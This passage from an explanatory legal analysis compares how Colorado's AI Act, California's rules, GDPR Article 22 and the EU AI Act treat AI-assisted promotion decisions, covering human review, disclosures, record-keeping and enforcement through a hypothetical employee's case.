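The AI Act, by contrast, lists systems intended for promotion decisions as high-risk, except for some that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence the outcome. These exceptions do not apply if the system profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate their performance at work. A language model that ranks employees would therefore be high-risk no matter how carefully a manager checked its ranking. A simple formula written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act, though Colorado's broader definition could cover it.

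### What makes a manager's decision independent

To rebut Colorado's presumption, an employer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. According to Staney, relevant evidence includes whether that person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI output
- had enough time to do so
- had authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject
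- made a decision that differed from the output.

Staney also quotes Fisher Phillips' warning that an employer cannot rebut the presumption merely by stating that a human made the final decision.

In A's case, the head had the necessary authority and probably the expertise. But the employer's own provenance log shows that the head spent 50 seconds on the case, opened no links and repeated an unsupported claim from the rationale. This would undermine the employer's argument. Deleting the log would not help, because the employer would then have no evidence to rebut the presumption.

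Suppose the head had instead spent half an hour comparing both files and recorded a choice before opening the ranking. The rules would probably produce different results:

| Rules | Approval after 50 seconds | Independent comparison first |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Presumption applies, with little evidence to rebut it | Presumption may still apply, but the employer has good evidence to rebut it |
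| California | Probably covered, because the head analysed little besides the output | Probably not covered |
| GDPR Article 22 | Could count as an automated decision | Unlikely to count as solely automated |
| EU AI Act | High-risk if a language model ranks the candidates | Also high-risk |

If an employer rebuts Colorado's presumption, the tool is not covered for that decision, and the runner-up loses the Act's rights to an explanation and a later review. An employer can therefore avoid duties under the Act by reviewing cases properly, but it might also avoid them by producing convincing paperwork without a proper review.

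In joint comments with two consumer and children's advocacy groups in October, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, called the draft rules a positive step but warned that employers and other users of these tools could exploit some provisions to evade responsibility. The Chamber had the opposite concern, that the rules would cover too many decisions in which people had exercised their own judgement.

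### The right to a later review

Colorado's Act lets someone who loses out in a covered decision ask the employer to have a person reconsider it. The Act calls this "meaningful human review" and requires a trained reviewer who can approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

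Crenshaw describes the Act as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision, and criticises the October draft for going further. But the Act itself sets other conditions, including a duty to consider primary evidence. The attorney general's rules may still be too detailed, but an employer could not comply with the Act just by giving a trained manager the authority to override decisions.

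The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, set out what such a review might involve. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. The employer would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. The reviewer's reasons would have to address the evidence in the case, not repeat how the tool generally works.

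The draft also prohibited automated decision-making tools from assisting with the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules kept this ban. For A's promotion, this should prevent the reviewer from asking the same model to defend its ranking. But the original rationale could still influence the reviewer if it is in the file.

The Act requires a review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, this depended on factors such as the harm, whether the decision could be reversed, the cost and the employer's size. The employer had to prove that a review was unreasonable. A large firm would struggle to argue that it could not spare someone to compare two promotion files, especially before the new role began.

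In one example in the draft, a shop's system refused a customer a credit card. The reviewer only had to confirm that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and did not have to examine the underlying evidence. Under the same approach, someone reviewing a promotion decision could confirm that the ranking formula worked without asking whether the supervisors' ratings were fair. A housing example in the draft went further and required the reviewer to consider new evidence that the system lacked.

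California requires employers to offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a person with authority to overturn it, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Exceptions include some hiring tools that assess only a candidate's ability to perform and do not unlawfully discriminate.

When the GDPR allows an automated decision under its contract or consent exceptions, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Guidance by European data protection authorities says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token review is not enough. The AI Act requires employers to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support. It also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the output, stay aware of automation bias and override the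 system.

### What the legal tests assume about reviewers

Experiments only partly support these conditions. Authority is necessary, since a reviewer who cannot change the decision cannot correct it. But the head of department had authority and still did not check A's migration project, and legal authority alone does not help managers detect a biased recommendation.

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people resist wrong advice. Physicians resisted it better than lay people did, but expertise did not protect the screeners at MIT Solve, and hiring experience made no detectable difference in Wilson and colleagues' study.

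The AI Act emphasizes awareness of automation bias, but whether awareness reduces that bias is also uncertain. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, researchers warned professionals that relying on one program could lead them to discriminate, yet its advice still made their choices more biased. Training has little direct support either, because the trial of AI-trained physicians had no untrained comparison group. More time could help, but experiments do not establish how much a manager needs.

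Colorado's use of disagreement as evidence is reasonable for judging whether a manager simply followed the tool, but disagreement does not show that the manager made a better decision. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, many of the professionals' overrides made the outcome worse. An employer that encouraged disagreement to strengthen its legal position could therefore make worse promotion decisions.

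Better evidence supports having people judge before they see the advice, although the main experiment involved trainee teachers. Neither California's test nor the EU laws require this order. Colorado's list gives weight to independent analysis, but a manager's analysis may be less independent than it looks if the manager has already read a persuasive rationale.

### What employers must explain

Colorado requires a general notice before an employer uses a covered tool, followed by a more detailed disclosure if the person loses out. A gets the promotion, so the detailed disclosure would go to the runner-up. Suppose the head approves the promotion on 3 March 2027, and the employer receives the runner-up's requests on 5 April. The deadlines that Staney reports would work out as follows:

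| What the employer must do | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Send the disclosure | 30 days after the decision | 2 April |
| Confirm the request for human review | 10 days after receiving it | 15 April |
| Provide more information about the tool | 15 days after the request | 20 April |
| Complete the human review | 45 days after the request | 20 May |

The Act requires the disclosure to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The disclosure must also explain the person's rights and how to request details such as the tool's name, version, developer and sources of personal data.

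The August draft was more specific about reasons and would not have let an employer say only that a decision followed its "internal standards or policies". In its promotion example, a system does not recommend a software developer for a management role, and two people review that result. The employer tells the developer that the main reasons were six years of performance scores and a technical assessment. If missing information had caused the refusal, the employer would have to disclose that too, which would help someone like Employee C, whose rating is missing.

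The draft also said that an employer would break the law if it could not accurately explain the main reasons for the tool's influence. The explanation would therefore have to be faithful as well as grounded. If a language model ranked A first partly because of A's name, the employer could not comply by citing accurate ratings, and would need counterfactual tests to look for the real factors.

Colorado's Act lets people correct factual errors in their data but not opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. The runner-up could correct a wrong start date, but probably not an unfair performance rating. A human reviewer could still question the rating if the review went beyond checking that the software worked.

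The Chamber also objected to provisions in the October draft that required employers to name every data source and disclose final scores on request. Crenshaw argues that tracing every supplier is impractical and that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. These concerns are more serious for fraud detection than for a promotion based on two figures in the employer's own files. Without the score, the runner-up might never learn that the ranking was almost a tie.

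California requires businesses to give people more information before using the tool. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this notice must cover the kinds of personal data that affect the output, how the business uses the output, the human's role and the alternative for people who opt out. People can later ask how the tool processed their data, what output it produced and how that output affected the decision.

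In the EU, people subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained this right in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

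The court suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell A's runner-up that a rating of 4.3 instead of 4.1 would have put them first. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

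The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a language model ranked candidates for promotion, the employer might describe the ranking's role and the promotion criteria fairly easily, but would find it much harder to show that those criteria actually produced the ranking.

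### What employers must keep

Colorado requires employers to keep records of their compliance for at least three years after each covered decision. Examples in the Act include version identifiers, change logs and documentation of major fixes. Developers must also keep records for at least three years after creating them.

Those examples are much narrower than the record of A's promotion. Version numbers would help an investigator identify the ranking formula but would not show what the head of department read. To rebut the presumption, the employer would need evidence from the decision, such as the files the head consulted and any judgement recorded before the ranking appeared.

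For later reviews, the August draft required employers to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the time of the review, the available evidence and a written justification. These records would make a superficial review easier to detect, though a reviewer could still write a plausible justification for a decision already made. Comparing reviewers' reasons with the original rationale could reveal copied claims, such as the one about A's migration project.

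The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log relevant events automatically. Employers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months could be too short for a firm that promotes staff once a year, because it might delete the logs from one round before it can compare that round with the next.

California's civil rights rules have applied to employers' use of AI since October 2025. They require employers to keep data from automated decisions for longer, according to the law firm Seyfarth. They also make bias testing, or its absence, relevant to discrimination claims, so either a test showing a disparity or a failure to test could help someone sue the employer.

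### Who can enforce the rules

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the Act. If the office considers a violation fixable, it must notify the employer and allow 60 days to fix it before suing. This requirement does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. For A's employer, a fix might mean sending the runner-up a late disclosure and offering a proper review.

The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of employers' duties. The attorney general's office instead said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and that the office has not defined those terms.

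Funding may also limit enforcement. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act in the 2026–27 budget year, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 extra full-time employees. New York City's difficulty in finding violations of its audit law suggests this may not be enough to check many employers, particularly those that decide for themselves that the Act does not cover their tools.

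The Act does not give the runner-up a new right to sue, but existing discrimination laws still apply. Complying with the Act is not a defence against a discrimination claim. Courts can divide responsibility between the employer and the software developer according to relative fault, and the Act generally voids contracts that would make one cover the other's liability for discrimination.

California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the state's rules on automated decisions. In the EU, people can complain to a data protection authority or sue over a breach of the GDPR. National authorities will enforce the AI Act's duties for employment systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.
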